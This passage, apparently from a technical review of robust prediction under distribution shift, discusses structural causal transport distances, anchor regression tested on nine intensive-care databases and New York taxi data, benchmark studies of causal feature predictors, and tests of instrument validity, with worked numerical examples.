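In their model the noise is additive, $X_i=f_i(X_{\mathrm{pa}(i)})+U_i$, where $X_{\mathrm{pa}(i)}$ stands for the direct causes of $X_i$, and the noise terms are independent of one another. An analyst who knows the functions can compute the noise behind any record by subtraction, $u_i=x_i-f_i(x_{\mathrm{pa}(i)})$, and can rebuild the record from its noise values. The cost of turning a record $x$ into $x'$ is the distance between their noise values. If each noise term is a single number, the simplest version is

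$$c(x,x')=\Big(\sum_i|u_i-u_i'|^p\Big)^{1/p},\qquad p\ge1.$$

A transport plan is compatible with the equations if it moves each variable's noise independently of the noise in the other variables. The *structural causal Wasserstein distance* is the lowest transport cost of any compatible plan. The shift set of radius $r$ contains every distribution within distance $r$ that the same equations can generate from independent noise.

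Ehyaei and colleagues prove that this set has an equivalent description in terms of the noise alone. Let $P_i$ be the training distribution of $U_i$ and $Q_i$ its new distribution. By their results the shift set consists of all distributions that the unchanged equations produce from independent noise with

$$\sum_i W(P_i,Q_i)^p\le r^p,$$

where $W$ is the ordinary Wasserstein distance for a single noise variable. An analyst can thus change the noise distributions one by one, within a shared budget, and run the equations forward to get the shifted data. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, also place Wasserstein balls on noise distributions, to learn mappings between a detailed and a coarse causal model.

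The proof also shows that, with this cost and independent noise on both sides, the optimal plan transports each noise variable separately even without the restriction on plans. The structural distance between two such distributions therefore equals the ordinary Wasserstein distance with the same cost. The set is smaller than an ordinary Wasserstein ball only because it excludes every distribution that the equations cannot generate from independent noise.

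### A dose and its effect

Let $X_1$ be the dose of a drug and $X_2$ its concentration in the blood, both measured from their averages, with

$$X_1=U_1,\qquad X_2=2X_1+U_2,$$

and independent standard normal noise. The noise values of a record are $x_1$ and $x_2-2x_1$. With $p=2$, changing the dose by $\Delta_1$ and the concentration by $\Delta_2$ costs

$$\sqrt{\Delta_1^2+(\Delta_2-2\Delta_1)^2}.$$

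The table compares this with the plain Euclidean cost $\sqrt{\Delta_1^2+\Delta_2^2}$.

| Change in the population | Plain distance | Structural distance |
|---|---|---|
| Dose rises by 1, concentration follows and rises by 2 | 2.24 | 1.00 |
| Dose rises by 1, concentration stays the same | 1.00 | 2.24 |
| Effect of a unit of dose falls from 2 to 1 | 0.87 | outside the set at every radius |

The first change requires one outside intervention, a higher dose, and the structural distance counts only that. The second also requires something else to lower the concentration by exactly 2, cancelling the effect of the dose, so the structural distance counts both interventions. The plain distance ranks the second change as the smaller one, so a plain ball of radius 1.5 contains only the second change, while a structural ball of the same radius contains only the first.

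The third change could easily happen, for instance in a hospital whose patients absorb the drug less well. Noise values computed with the old equation would then be correlated with the dose, so no radius is large enough to include that hospital. Anchor regression has the same limitation because it also holds the effects between variables fixed.

Ehyaei and colleagues prove that their set lies inside three larger ones. The smallest of these respects the causal graph but not the equations, the next respects only the order of the variables, and the largest is the ordinary ball. For example, with the noise-based cost, the ordinary ball includes the weaker drug effect once its radius reaches 0.73. The order-based and graph-based sets include it at 1.00, and the structural set excludes it at every radius. The nesting requires all four sets to use the same cost, so a structural ball can contain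 a change that a Euclidean ball of the same radius leaves out.

### What this does to a predictor

Suppose a hospital predicts the concentration as $b$ times the dose. For squared error, the exact worst-case risk can be computed from the means and variances of the noise. The table shows this risk for a radius of 1.

| Coefficient $b$ | Plain Euclidean ball | Ordinary ball, noise-based cost | Structural set |
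|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 5.83 |
| 2 | 10.47 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The Euclidean ball leads to a coefficient of 1, half the true effect, because changing the dose without the concentration has a low transport cost and a smaller coefficient guards against that change. Under the noise-based cost, a coefficient of 2 is best at every radius, with or without the restriction to independent noise. The transport cost alone therefore determines the choice of predictor here, and the restriction only lowers the certificate for other predictors. For example, with $b=1$ the residual is $U_1+U_2$, and an adversary in the ordinary ball can increase both noise terms together, but the structural set rules out such joint shifts.

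Shrinking the coefficient is sometimes appropriate. If nurses at the next hospital record doses carelessly, the recorded dose changes but the concentration does not, and the Euclidean ball protects against exactly this kind of shift. Under the structural distance, the same shift is large and would require an unlikely coincidence, unless the analyst adds the recorded dose to the graph as a separate variable.

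The radius is somewhat easier to interpret than before. A radius of 1 covers an intervention that adds 1 to the dose, or one that adds 0.7 to both the dose and the concentration. But it also covers changes in spread, and the analyst must still decide how a unit of dose compares with a unit of concentration.

### What the analyst has to know

The method requires the graph, the equation for every variable, noise that the analyst can recover from the data, and no hidden confounders linking the variables. Anchor regression requires none of these. The structural method does not cover the two-gene system, because the third gene is unmeasured. It also does not cover the decision to order a test, because the analyst cannot recover the noise behind it. If a doctor tests 73 percent of sick patients, the analyst can tell from a test order only that the noise fell in the range that leads to a test, not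 its exact value. Ehyaei and colleagues expect their results to extend beyond additive noise, but only to models where each record corresponds to exactly one set of noise values.

Analysts usually have to estimate the equations, and even a small error matters for the exact set. Suppose the analyst estimates the effect of the dose as 1.9 instead of 2. The computed noise of the concentration is then $U_2+0.1\,U_1$, which is slightly correlated with the dose. The true training distribution is therefore outside the structural set at every radius, so the certificate doesn't cover even the hospital that supplied the data. The set does contain distributions very close to the training distribution, so the computed bound may still be nearly right, but the proof no longer applies.

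A relaxed version avoids this sudden exclusion. It permits every plan $\pi$ but adds a penalty to the cost,

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\otimes),$$

where $\pi_\otimes$ is the version of the plan that handles each noise variable separately. A very large $\lambda$ gives back the structural distance, and $\lambda$ near zero gives the ordinary one. In the example with 1.9, the penalty for leaving the training distribution as it is comes to only about $0.005\,\lambda$. The relaxation also makes the distance practical to compute, because the problem becomes a difference of two convex functions that standard transport algorithms can handle step by step.

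For this relaxed distance, Ehyaei and colleagues prove that if the equations are continuous and the variables have a bounded range, the result with estimated equations approaches the true result as the largest error in any equation goes to zero. They call this convergence result a finite-sample guarantee, but it gives no sample size or rate, so an analyst can't use it to decide how much to enlarge the radius for a given estimation error.

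If the equations are known, the structure does reduce the data needed. For an ordinary Wasserstein ball, the radius needed to allow for sampling error with $N$ records and $d$ variables shrinks only like $N^{-1/d}$ when $d$ is large. The structural method estimates each noise distribution separately and forms every combination of observed values across the noise variables. If each noise term is a single number, the radius then shrinks like $N^{-1/(2p)}$. With ten variables and $p=1$, halving the radius takes about 1,000 times as much data for the ordinary ball and four times as much for the structural set. The constants still grow with the number of variables.

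### Two simulated variables

The paper's experiments use simulated data on age and education, where education equals $\alpha$ times age plus noise, and involve no trained predictor or real shift. Ehyaei and colleagues drew 10,000 distributions from the structural set and 10,000 from the graph-based set, then compared the largest expected loss they found in each. When the loss was the squared difference between age and education, the graph-based set's worst case was 5.5 percent higher at a radius of 0.1 and 29.6 percent higher at 0.4. When the loss was the squared sum, it was only 1.1 and 1.9 percent higher at the same radii.

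These figures come from random searches, so the true worst case in either set could be higher. The largest gap may be too large. By an exact calculation with $p=2$ and the noise-based cost, the worst case for the squared difference over the ordinary ball of radius 0.4 is at most 19 percent above that over the structural set, for any $\alpha$. The graph-based set lies inside the ordinary ball, so the same limit applies to its worst case. Either the search missed the worst structural distributions, or the experiment measured distance in another way.

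Squared error in a linear system is an easy case. For other losses, no one yet has a simple dual formula for the worst-case risk, and Ehyaei and colleagues leave finding one to future work. One obstacle is that the structural set isn't convex. If two hospitals' patient populations are both in the set but differ in the noise of both variables, pooling them generally makes the noise terms correlated, which puts the pooled population outside the set.

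### "Causal" can just mean "without looking ahead"

The term "causal optimal transport" usually refers to transport between random processes that unfold over time, rather than transport that follows a causal graph. *Analytical Approach to Continuous-Time Causal Optimal Transport* (2026) credits the term to Rémi Lassalle, who studied transport between such processes. *Causal transport on path space* (2024) explains that a transport is causal in this sense if it uses at any time only the information available at that time. For example, a plan that alters Monday's share price cannot depend on Tuesday's. *Sensitivity of causal distributionally robust optimization* (2024) builds its shift sets on this condition, which involves no claim about which variable causes which.

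The graph-based distance comes from *Optimal transport and Wasserstein distances for causal models* (2023), which replaces temporal order with a causal graph. One reason is that the average treatment effect can differ greatly between distributions that are almost identical in the ordinary Wasserstein distance. Suppose a blood marker reads 0 for mild cases and 0.001 for severe ones, and doctors mostly treat the severe ones. Setting every reading to 0 hardly moves the data, but it removes the information needed to adjust for severity, so the estimated effect may change greatly. With the graph-based distance, the difference in the effect between two distributions is at most proportional to the distance between them.

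In *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure*, Zhang and Wang (2026) use "causal" to mean not looking ahead. In one of their problems, a retailer must decide how much to stock after seeing the weather $X$ but before seeing the demand $Y$. A transport plan that moves an old record $(\hat X,\hat Y)$ to a new one $(X,Y)$ is causal if $X$ is independent of $\hat Y$ given $\hat X$. In the retailer's case, this means that once the old weather is given, the new weather doesn't depend on the old demand.

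A simplified version of their illustration shows the kind of plan this rules out. The old records all have average weather, coded as 0, and demand is −1.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. In the new distribution, half the days are cold with $(X,Y)=(-1,-1)$ and half are warm with $(1,1)$. The ordinary plan with the smallest average squared distance, 1.25, moves the low-demand records to cold days and the high-demand records to warm days. A causal plan must split each kind of record evenly between cold and warm days, which raises the average to 4.25.

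The condition does not require demand to respond to the weather. In the drug example, where $X$ is the dose and $Y$ is the concentration, raising every dose by 1 while leaving the concentrations alone is a causal plan. With the usual Euclidean cost, the distance is 1.00 for this plan and 2.24 if the concentrations respond to the doses. These are the plain distances from the first table, so the implausible change is still the smaller one under this causal distance.

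The weaker condition is easier to work with. It needs no structural equations, and Zhang and Wang derive an exact dual formula for the worst-case risk after adding a term that keeps the shifted distributions continuous. But if each weather reading occurs only once in the data, $\hat X$ determines $\hat Y$, and every plan satisfies the condition. In their simulated stocking problem, one version of the method was then identical to its non-causal counterpart and removed on average 60.6 percent of the excess loss of ordinary training. With five or ten demand values per reading, the condition did restrict the plans, and the method removed 45.7 and 42.3 percent respectively. On average it performed better than the non-causal counterpart in nearly all configurations.

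## Tests on real shifts in hospitals, cities and tabular data

Ehyaei and colleagues tested their transport distance on simulated data, where they chose the shifts themselves. Hospitals are a harder case because they differ in patients, equipment, record systems and treatment habits at once, and nobody knows the causal model behind those differences. Anchor regression has had one large test across hospitals, *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, a 2025 preprint published in a journal in 2026. It covers 400,000 patients and about 10 million observations. Before it, many methods for generalising to new hospitals had shown little benefit over simple baselines on intensive-care data.

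### Nine intensive-care databases

The patients come from nine databases on three continents. Six form the core: one each from Amsterdam, Salzburg and Switzerland, two from the same Boston hospital under different record systems, and one from 207 hospitals across the United States. The researchers set the other three apart in advance as "truly out-of-distribution". Two of these are from China, one from a children's hospital in Zhejiang province and one from a hospital in Zigong that contributed only patients with a suspected infection. The third is from 12 hospitals around Chicago and has sparser records.

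The models predict whether a patient will develop circulatory failure within 8 hours and whether they will develop acute kidney injury within 48 hours. They also predict the logarithms of blood lactate in 4 hours and of creatinine, a marker of kidney function, in 24 hours. Each model uses between 100 and 200 features that summarise a patient's recent vital signs, laboratory tests and treatments. The main anchor is the identity of the database. The researchers trained on the other five core databases when testing on a core database, and on all six when testing on one of the three non-core databases.

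They compared ordinary training (γ = 1) with stronger anchor penalties, for linear models and for anchor boosting. Boosting adds small decision trees one at a time, each fitted to the remaining errors. The anchor penalty depends on database means, so changing the prediction in one leaf of a tree affects the best values for the other leaves, and the software solves for all of a tree's leaf values together.

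The table shows the reduction in mean squared error for creatinine with γ above 1. A dash means the study reports no notable gain.

| Test database | Anchor boosting | Linear anchor regression |
|---|---|---|
| Children's hospital, Zhejiang | about 3% | 1–3% |
| Zigong | – | 1–3% |
| Chicago area | about 1% | – |
| Salzburg | – | 1–3% |
| 207 US hospitals | about 1% | small |
| Boston, 2001–2008 | about 1% | small |
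| Switzerland | about 1% | – |
| Boston, 2008–2022 | – | – |
| Amsterdam | – | – |

For acute kidney injury, anchor boosting improved the area under the precision-recall curve, a common score for rare events, by about 4 percent at the children's hospital and 1 percent at some of the others. For lactate and circulatory failure, the anchor penalty also helped on only some of the databases, often the three outlying ones.

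These gains assume a well-chosen γ, but someone has to choose it before seeing the new hospital's outcomes. Cross-validation across the core databases typically selected a γ between 1 and 4, which the researchers consider reasonable for another core database but too small for the outsiders. In the linear models, the best γ also fell about tenfold with each tenfold increase in the ordinary penalty on the coefficients, and the researchers know of no explanation for this.

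### How far away the new hospitals were

The published summary statistics allow a rough check on whether these hospitals were inside the shift set. In the linear anchor model, a database's mean outcome moves in proportion to its shift. A strength γ can therefore cover a new database only if the squared distance of its mean outcome from the training mean is at most γ times the average squared distance for the training databases. Across the core databases, the mean log creatinine, weighted by number of observations, is 0.23, and a database's mean is typically only 0.04 away from it.

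| Test database | Mean log creatinine | Smallest γ that could cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago area | 0.25 | below 1 |
| Zigong | 0.05 | about 20 |
| Children's hospital, Zhejiang | −0.38 | about 200 |

With a γ between 1 and 4, the guarantee would cover neither Chinese hospital, even if every assumption of the theorem held. The calculation gives only a minimum for γ, because a hospital whose creatinine shift is small enough may still have shifted too far in another variable. Any improvement at the children's hospital with γ below 200 would still be useful, but the theorem wouldn't explain it.

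The intensive-care study also tried other anchors: the database combined with admission type, insurance, ward and year; individual patients; and diagnosis codes. Hospitals usually assign diagnosis codes at the end of a stay, so the codes depend on what happened to the patient and violate the requirement that anchors be exogenous. With these codes the penalty could still lower the error for lactate. The researchers take this as a sign that the method tolerates some violations of its assumptions, which matters to a hospital without an exogenous anchor. But because accuracy can improve even when a central assumption is false, a gain in accuracy is weak evidence for the causal model.

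### When local patients are worth more

To judge whether a 1 percent reduction in squared error matters, the researchers asked how many of its own patients a hospital would need to train an equally accurate model. They drew random groups of 25, 35, 50 and more patients from the test hospital, trained a model on each group, and repeated this 20 times. Measured in patients, the anchor penalty roughly doubled the value of the outside data in the best cases, which were the older Boston database for boosting and the US, Salzburg and Zigong databases for linear models. The 3 percent gain for the children's hospital looked less impressive by this measure, because fewer than 100 of its own patients were enough to match the anchor models on creatinine.

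A hospital with some data of its own can also refit the outside model. For a linear model, the researchers estimated new coefficients from local patients and shrank them towards the outside ones. For trees, they kept the splits and updated only the values in the leaves. This gives three ranges:

- With very few local patients, the outside model does best as it is.
- With more, the refitted model does best.
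- With very many, a model trained only on local patients does best, and the outside data add nothing.

For boosted trees on the five core databases other than Salzburg, a purely local model matched the unmodified outside model at about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients. The outside data stopped helping altogether at about 10,000 to 50,000. Part of this second range is extrapolated, since the Amsterdam database, for example, has only about 20,000 patients. The thresholds were generally lower for Salzburg and the three non-core databases.

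*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* cites a much larger foundation model for intensive care that relies on scale instead of a causal penalty. At new hospitals, that model also performed about as well as one trained on several thousand local patients. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on many outside patients, and the anchor penalty adds to it in some hospitals.

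### Taxi fares before and during the pandemic

New York's yellow taxi data provide hundreds of environments in which to look for rare, extreme shifts, far more than the nine databases. Londschien predicted the logarithm of the total amount paid for a trip from its distance, duration, time of day, payment type and a few other features, with the pickup zone as the anchor. The training data were 6,033,360 trips from July 2019 in 261 zones. The test data were 202,790 trips from April 2020, when the pandemic had changed who took taxis and where.

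The comparison uses the mean risk over zones, weighted by their April trips, and the average risk in the worst tenth, meaning the highest-risk zones that together account for a tenth of the April trips. Lowering the tail fraction α from 1 (ordinary anchor regression) to 0.1 while also lowering γ reduced the risk in the worst tenth at a similar mean risk. This held for linear models, boosted trees and neural networks, although the theorem behind the tail average covers only linear models. In a smaller analysis of 300,000 July trips in 242 zones, the linear method with α = 0.1 and γ = 1 had about 14 percent lower risk in the worst tenth than ordinary anchor regression with γ = 16.

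The highlighted fits are those with similar mean risk in April. Matching on mean risk makes the tail comparison fair, since either method could otherwise look better in the tail by accepting a higher mean. However, an analyst in July 2019 could not have done this matching, because it requires the fares from April 2020. The result shows that a better combination of α and γ existed, but not whether cross-validation on the July data would have found it.

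The test also differs from the theorem's setting. The shift set extends the differences between zones in July, whereas the pandemic changed the same zones over time. That change need not follow the directions in which the zones differed before it, so the lower tail risk might reflect some overlap between the two kinds of variation or a more general benefit of treating zones evenly.

### Sixteen tests of causal features

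The gains in hospitals and taxis came from models that can use features that don't cause the outcome and that penalise some of their errors. A simpler approach is to use only the features that cause the outcome. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 classification tasks, including predicting income, voting, diabetes, unemployment and death in hospital. Each dataset has several domains (racial groups, for diabetes), so they could train models on some and test them on another.

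They used published research and advice from a medical practitioner to sort the features. *Causal* features almost certainly affect the outcome, and the reverse effect is hard to argue. For diabetes, these include education and former smoking. *Arguably causal* features also include those where the effect could run both ways, such as obesity. *Anti-causal* features are consequences of the outcome, such as the high blood pressure that diabetes can bring on. The causal groups were often very small:

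| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

In all 16 tasks, models with all features had the highest accuracy in both the training domains and the new one, up to the margin of error. Models with arguably causal features came next, and those with causal features came last. In 7 tasks, accuracy also dropped significantly less between domains with all features than with causal features. The drop was smaller with causal features only for hospital mortality, where the model predicted survival for practically everyone, which made it stable but useless to a doctor. In 7 of the 16 tasks, models with causal features did little more than predict the most common outcome.

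In all five tasks that had anti-causal features, adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain. This happened even though anti-causal features should be the riskiest, since their relation to the outcome can change from place to place. By themselves, they sometimes did extremely badly in the new domain.

Nastl and Hardt also tried five methods that search for invariant predictors, including *invariant risk minimisation*, on the eight tasks with enough training domains. None did better than a standard model with the arguably causal features. Algorithms that try to discover causes from the data rarely returned any. To check how they had sorted the features, Nastl and Hardt dropped and added single features and drew 500 random subsets of features for each task. The only exception to the main result was a task about whether students answer a question correctly. Leaving out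 the skill that the question tested improved accuracy in the new domain, although that skill is one of the clearest causes in the study.

They suggest a simple reason why using all the features works. If the domains are reweightings of one another, the best classifier in one is also the best in the others. This requires the weights to depend only on the features, so that people with the same features have the same outcome probabilities in every domain. On tabular data with relatively few features, standard models often come close to this best classifier, and removing features then only discards information.

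### Which relationships changed

Whether that explanation holds depends on what differs between the domains. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined the income, public health coverage and voting datasets, three of those where causal features had done worst. They used plots from the original study that show how much each feature's relation to the outcome changes between domains, which is called *concept shift*.

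Many of the features labelled causal changed the most. These included place of birth and race in the income data, and age and two kinds of disability in the health coverage data. Many of the features with no causal label hardly changed. A model with all features could therefore use stable information that the causal model did not have, so its better performance is unsurprising.

Machlanski and colleagues suggest that the supposed causes were unstable because they were mislabelled or because hidden confounders differed between domains. The theory guarantees stability only for a mechanism with all of its inputs, and a survey rarely records every cause of a person's income. They conclude that the results are better evidence about whether the assumptions hold in these datasets than about whether causal predictors generalise. Nastl and Hardt had similarly said that their findings don't contradict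 the theory and that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in such data. The two groups differ mainly in that Machlanski and colleagues fault the original study for not checking whether features were stable before using them. That check requires outcomes from the new domain, which are available in a benchmark but usually arrive too late in deployment.

Whether anchor regression's guarantee applies depends on the kind of concept shift. If people in one state simply earn more than people with the same features elsewhere, only the level of the outcome shifts, which the anchor model allows. If a year of education adds less to income in that state, an effect has changed, and the guarantee does not apply. An unstable relation in a plot may reflect either kind of shift. Three datasets are also too few to show which kind is more common in tabular data, especially as Machlanski and colleagues picked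 them for their large gaps in accuracy.

### Why this does not refute bounded shifts

A predictor restricted to causes protects against arbitrarily large changes in everything else. In the two-gene system it had a higher risk than least squares until the shift exceeded 2, so theory predicts that it will do worse under mild shifts. Nastl and Hardt confirmed this in simulations, where causal features did better only under strong shifts. They did not test anchor regression on the 16 tasks.

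A small simulation by Machlanski and colleagues makes it possible to compare the three approaches directly. The outcome is

$$y=ax+s\,b^\top r+\varepsilon,$$

where $x$ is the causal feature, $r$ contains the other features, and $s$ equals 1 in training. They tested $s=1$, where the model with all features did better, and $s=-1$, where the causal model did. The values in between are more informative. Suppose $x$ and $r$ are unrelated, and let $V$ be the variance of $b^\top r$. A predictor that gives the other features $c$ times their training weight then has an excess squared error of $(s-c)^2V$. The table gives this error in units of $V$.

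| Predictor | $s=1$ | $s=0.7$ | $s=0.4$ | $s=0$ | $s=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features, $c=1$ | 0 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Reduced weight, $c=0.7$ | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 2.89 |
| Causal feature only, $c=0$ | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0 | 1.00 |

The causal predictor outperforms the model with all features only once the other relations have lost more than half their strength. If an analyst can bound $s$ between 0.4 and 1, the best choice is $c=0.7$, with a worst-case excess of 0.09, compared with 0.36 for the model with all features and 1.00 for the causal predictor. This does not show up in a benchmark that compares only the first and last rows. The shift here changes a coefficient, which anchor regression holds fixed, but the case for a bounded set is the same.

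Still, the results on the 16 tasks are a reason to expect less from bounded methods. If ordinary models with all features lose little accuracy in a new domain, the shifts are probably mild, in which case the best γ is close to 1. The small gains in most of the intensive-care databases are consistent with this.

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why invariant predictors often perform worse than ordinarily trained ones. The invariant features usually cannot be identified from the available domains, and even the right set may predict poorly in the target domain. Bounded-shift methods address the second problem by keeping non-invariant features. However, they still optimize for the worst distribution in a set, while a hospital with some labelled patients of its own needs a predictor that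 works well on one particular distribution.

For a hospital in that situation, Kostin and colleagues study a different way to use causal knowledge in linear regression. The analyst lists the sets of features that might be invariant, trains one model on each set using the large outside dataset, and then uses the local cases to choose among the models or combine them. For example, if the analyst is unsure whether a symptom of skin cancer behaves differently in the new population, one model uses only the causes of the disease and a second also uses the symptom.

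The procedure needs a number of local cases proportional to $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the risk of the best model and the risks of the others. No procedure can reliably work with fewer, and ordinary cross-validation may need a number proportional to $1/\Delta^2$. Ignoring constants, a gap of 0.01 requires on the order of 100 local cases with the new procedure and may require 10,000 with cross-validation. The guarantee also requires enough outside data and a limit on how much the features shift. Causal knowledge helps most where the new population differs most, because large causal shifts produce large gaps between the models.

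### What these tests measure

All of these studies report how well a predictor did in new environments, but the intensive-care and taxi studies do not report whether the risk stayed below the certificate computed from the training data. A predictor can have lower error than least squares while its risk still exceeds the certificate. Even when the risk stays below the certificate, the certificate may be too high to be useful.

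For a linear model, an analyst with outcomes from a new hospital could check the two parts of the risk separately. The risk is the square of the hospital's mean residual plus the variance of its residuals. Under the theorem, the variance should equal its training value $a$, and the squared mean should be at most $\gamma c$, where $c$ is the average squared mean residual in training.

In the intensive-care study, errors varied between databases by much more than the anchor penalty changed them, and the databases with the largest errors were not necessarily those with the largest shifts. The researchers conclude that the noise level differs between hospitals, so the error at a noisy hospital could exceed its certificate without any shift in the mean. Anchor boosting and the area under the precision-recall curve have no certificate to compare with.

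In their sepsis study, Subbaswamy and colleagues compared predicted worst-case accuracy with real accuracy at only one hospital. They had used that hospital's test-ordering rate to choose the size of the shift set.

Testing on more hospitals would help, but slowly. If a certificate had held in all nine intensive-care databases, and these were independent draws from the hospitals where someone might use the model, it could still fail in up to 28 percent of such hospitals, at the 95 percent confidence level. With only the three outside databases, the figure would be 63 percent.

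## Whether the structural assumption can be checked better than the radius

Results from nine hospitals don't determine how well a model will perform at a tenth, so anyone who uses a certificate has to judge its assumptions. Some shift sets require stronger assumptions than others.

| Shift set | What must stay fixed | What limits the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Ball around the training distribution | Nothing | A radius |
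| Anchor regression | Linear equations and noise; anchors unrelated to the noise | Only directions that the anchors moved, up to strength γ |
| Worst conditional subpopulation | Every mechanism except the chosen one; no unrecorded cause behind both it and its consequences | A subset proportion |
| Bounded parametric shift | The same | A formula for the change, with bounds on δ |
| Structural transport | Every equation; independent noise | A shared budget for changes in the noise |

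Every entry in the last column includes a number that someone has to choose, and γ is still a kind of radius. The causal methods add the assumptions in the middle column, which an analyst can examine using the training data, the way the data were collected, or cases from the new site. A test can refute an assumption, but passing it supports the assumption only if the test would probably have detected a violation.

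### Two models that fit the same batches

In the two-gene system of Rothenhäusler and colleagues, $X=A+H+\varepsilon_X$ and $Y=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y$. Compare it with a system that has no hidden gene:

$$X=A+n,\qquad Y=2X-A+e,$$

where $n$ and $e$ are independent normal variables with variances 2 and 3. Here a unit of $X$ raises $Y$ by two instead of one, and the batch also acts on $Y$ directly. Within a batch, $X$ has mean $A$ and variance 2 in both systems, $Y$ has mean $A$ and variance 11, and their covariance is 4. Because all the noise is Gaussian, the two systems produce exactly the same distribution of $(A,X,Y)$. No number of samples from these batches can tell them apart.

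Anchor regression with γ = 5 therefore gives the same coefficient, 9/7, and the same certificate, 4.43, in both systems. The certificate is correct in both by Theorem 1, but it covers different changes. In the first system the batch enters only the equation for $X$, so the certificate covers shifts of $X$ alone by up to √5. In the second the batch enters both equations, and the certificate covers only changes that shift $X$ by $t$ and the equation for $Y$ by $-t$. The table shows the risk in each system if $X$ alone shifts by √5.

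| Predictor | Coefficient | With hidden gene | Without hidden gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor regression, γ = 0 | 2 | 8.00 | 3.00 |
| Least squares, γ = 1 | 5/3 | 5.44 | 3.78 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 9/7 | 4.43 | 6.57 |
| Limit, γ → ∞ | 1 | 5.00 | 10.00 |

In the second system, every increase in γ raises the risk under this shift. The analyst can compute 4.43 from the data, but the data do not determine whether that number applies to a shift of $X$ alone.

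These two systems are members of a larger family. For any number $\beta$, the equation

$$Y=\beta X+(1-\beta)A+\xi$$

fits the same data if the noise $\xi$ may be correlated with the noise in $X$, as a hidden confounder would make it. This holds even when the noise is not Gaussian. If $X$ alone shifts by √5, the γ = 5 predictor has a risk of $4.02+5(\beta-9/7)^2$, which can be arbitrarily large. The risk under this shift is thus only partially identified, even though the training batches did move $X$. The quantity $1-\beta$ is the direct effect of the batch on $Y$. An analyst who can argue that it is at most 0.2 in either direction gets a bound of 5.20.

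Some users don't need to know which system is correct. If a new batch differs from the average in the same way as the old batches did, but up to √5 times as strongly, the risk is at most 4.43 in both systems. A laboratory that expects such a batch can rely on this bound, but one that plans to give a drug that raises $X$ cannot.

An experiment can distinguish the two systems. If the laboratory raises $X$ by one unit in a random half of its samples, without changing the batch, $Y$ rises by 1 in the first system and by 2 in the second. With 200 samples in each half, the estimated effect has a standard error of about 0.33. The laboratory could also hold $X$ fixed in a few control samples and process them in every batch. If $Y$ still changes between batches, the batch affects $Y$ by a route other than $X$.

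### Exogenous anchors and valid instruments

Anchor regression requires the batch label to be unrelated to the noise, though the label need not be an instrument. Suppose a technician puts all samples with high activity of the hidden gene into one batch and the rest into the other. The batch means of both measured genes then differ, although nothing outside the system has shifted them. The anchor formula treats this difference as a shift of the hidden gene. For the least-squares coefficient, which is 2 here, it gives a certificate of 5.55 at γ = 5. If the hidden gene really shifted as far as this γ allows in a new, unsorted batch, the risk would be higher, at 6.18.

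The variances and covariances are equal in the two batches, so comparing them would not reveal the sorting. The distributions are skewed in opposite directions, which an analyst could see in a large sample, but only by checking for it. Randomly allocating samples to batches rules out sorting. No one can allocate patients to hospitals this way, so the analyst has to use knowledge of how patients arrive to argue that they were not sorted.

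To apply the certificate to shifts of $X$ alone, the analyst needs an assumption that anchor regression itself does not make, namely that the anchor affects $Y$ only through $X$. Pearl (2013), in *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables*, a conference paper from 1995, derived a test for discrete variables. If $Z$ is a valid instrument for the effect of $X$ on $Y$, then for every value $x$

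$$\sum_y\max_z P(X=x,\,Y=y\mid Z=z)\le1.$$

For example, suppose 60 percent of patients at one hospital go without a drug and recover, while at a second hospital 70 percent go without it and don't recover. If the hospitals treat the same kinds of patients and affect recovery only through the drug, a patient who recovers without the drug at one hospital would also do so at the other. No kind of patient can then belong to both groups, but the two groups add up to 130 percent, so at least one of the assumptions about the hospitals must be wrong.

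The inequality can detect a very bad instrument but misses many other bad ones. Pearl also explains how a clinical trial's design helps to interpret a violation. Randomising treatment assignment rules out a common cause of assignment and outcome, so a violation points to a direct effect of assignment on outcome. An effective placebo rules out that direct effect, so a violation points to a common cause instead.

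The test does not work when $X$ is continuous. Pearl shows that any joint normal distribution of the three variables fits a valid-instrument model as long as $Z$ and $X$ are correlated. Given data from the system without a hidden gene, his construction returns a model in which the batch is a valid instrument and the coefficient of $X$ is 1, as in the two-gene system. He conjectured that the same holds for every distribution with a continuous $X$. *Instrumentality Tests Revisited* (2013) also reports that no test exists in this case, but *Testability of instrument validity under continuous endogenous variables* (Gunsilius, 2018) describes that argument as limited to discrete outcomes and instruments, and proves the general conjecture.

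The proof uses the fact that, when $X$ is continuous, $X$ and a hidden variable can together determine the instrument. Let the instrument $Z$ and the hidden variable $U$ lie between 0 and 1, and let $X$ be the fractional part of their sum. If $U=0.9$ and $X=0.2$, then $Z$ must be 0.3. An outcome that formally depends only on $X$ and $U$ can therefore depend on $Z$ in any way. Gunsilius shows that every test is then at most as likely to reject an invalid instrument as to reject some valid one, even with unlimited data. Requiring continuous or monotone relationships makes the assumption testable in principle, but he expects practical tests based on these restrictions alone to have little power.

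Linear models allow another check if there are more instruments than predictors. Suppose room temperature also shifts $X$ and affects nothing else directly. In the first system, the ratio of the effect on $Y$ to the effect on $X$ is 1 for both the batch and the temperature. In the second, it is 1 for the batch and 2 for the temperature. The Sargan-Hansen J test checks whether these ratios differ by more than sampling error. According to *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression* (2025), it tests linearity and exogeneity jointly, so a rejection doesn't show which failed. If temperature also disturbs the measurement of $Y$ in the same proportion as the batch does, both ratios equal 1 and the test can't detect the problem.

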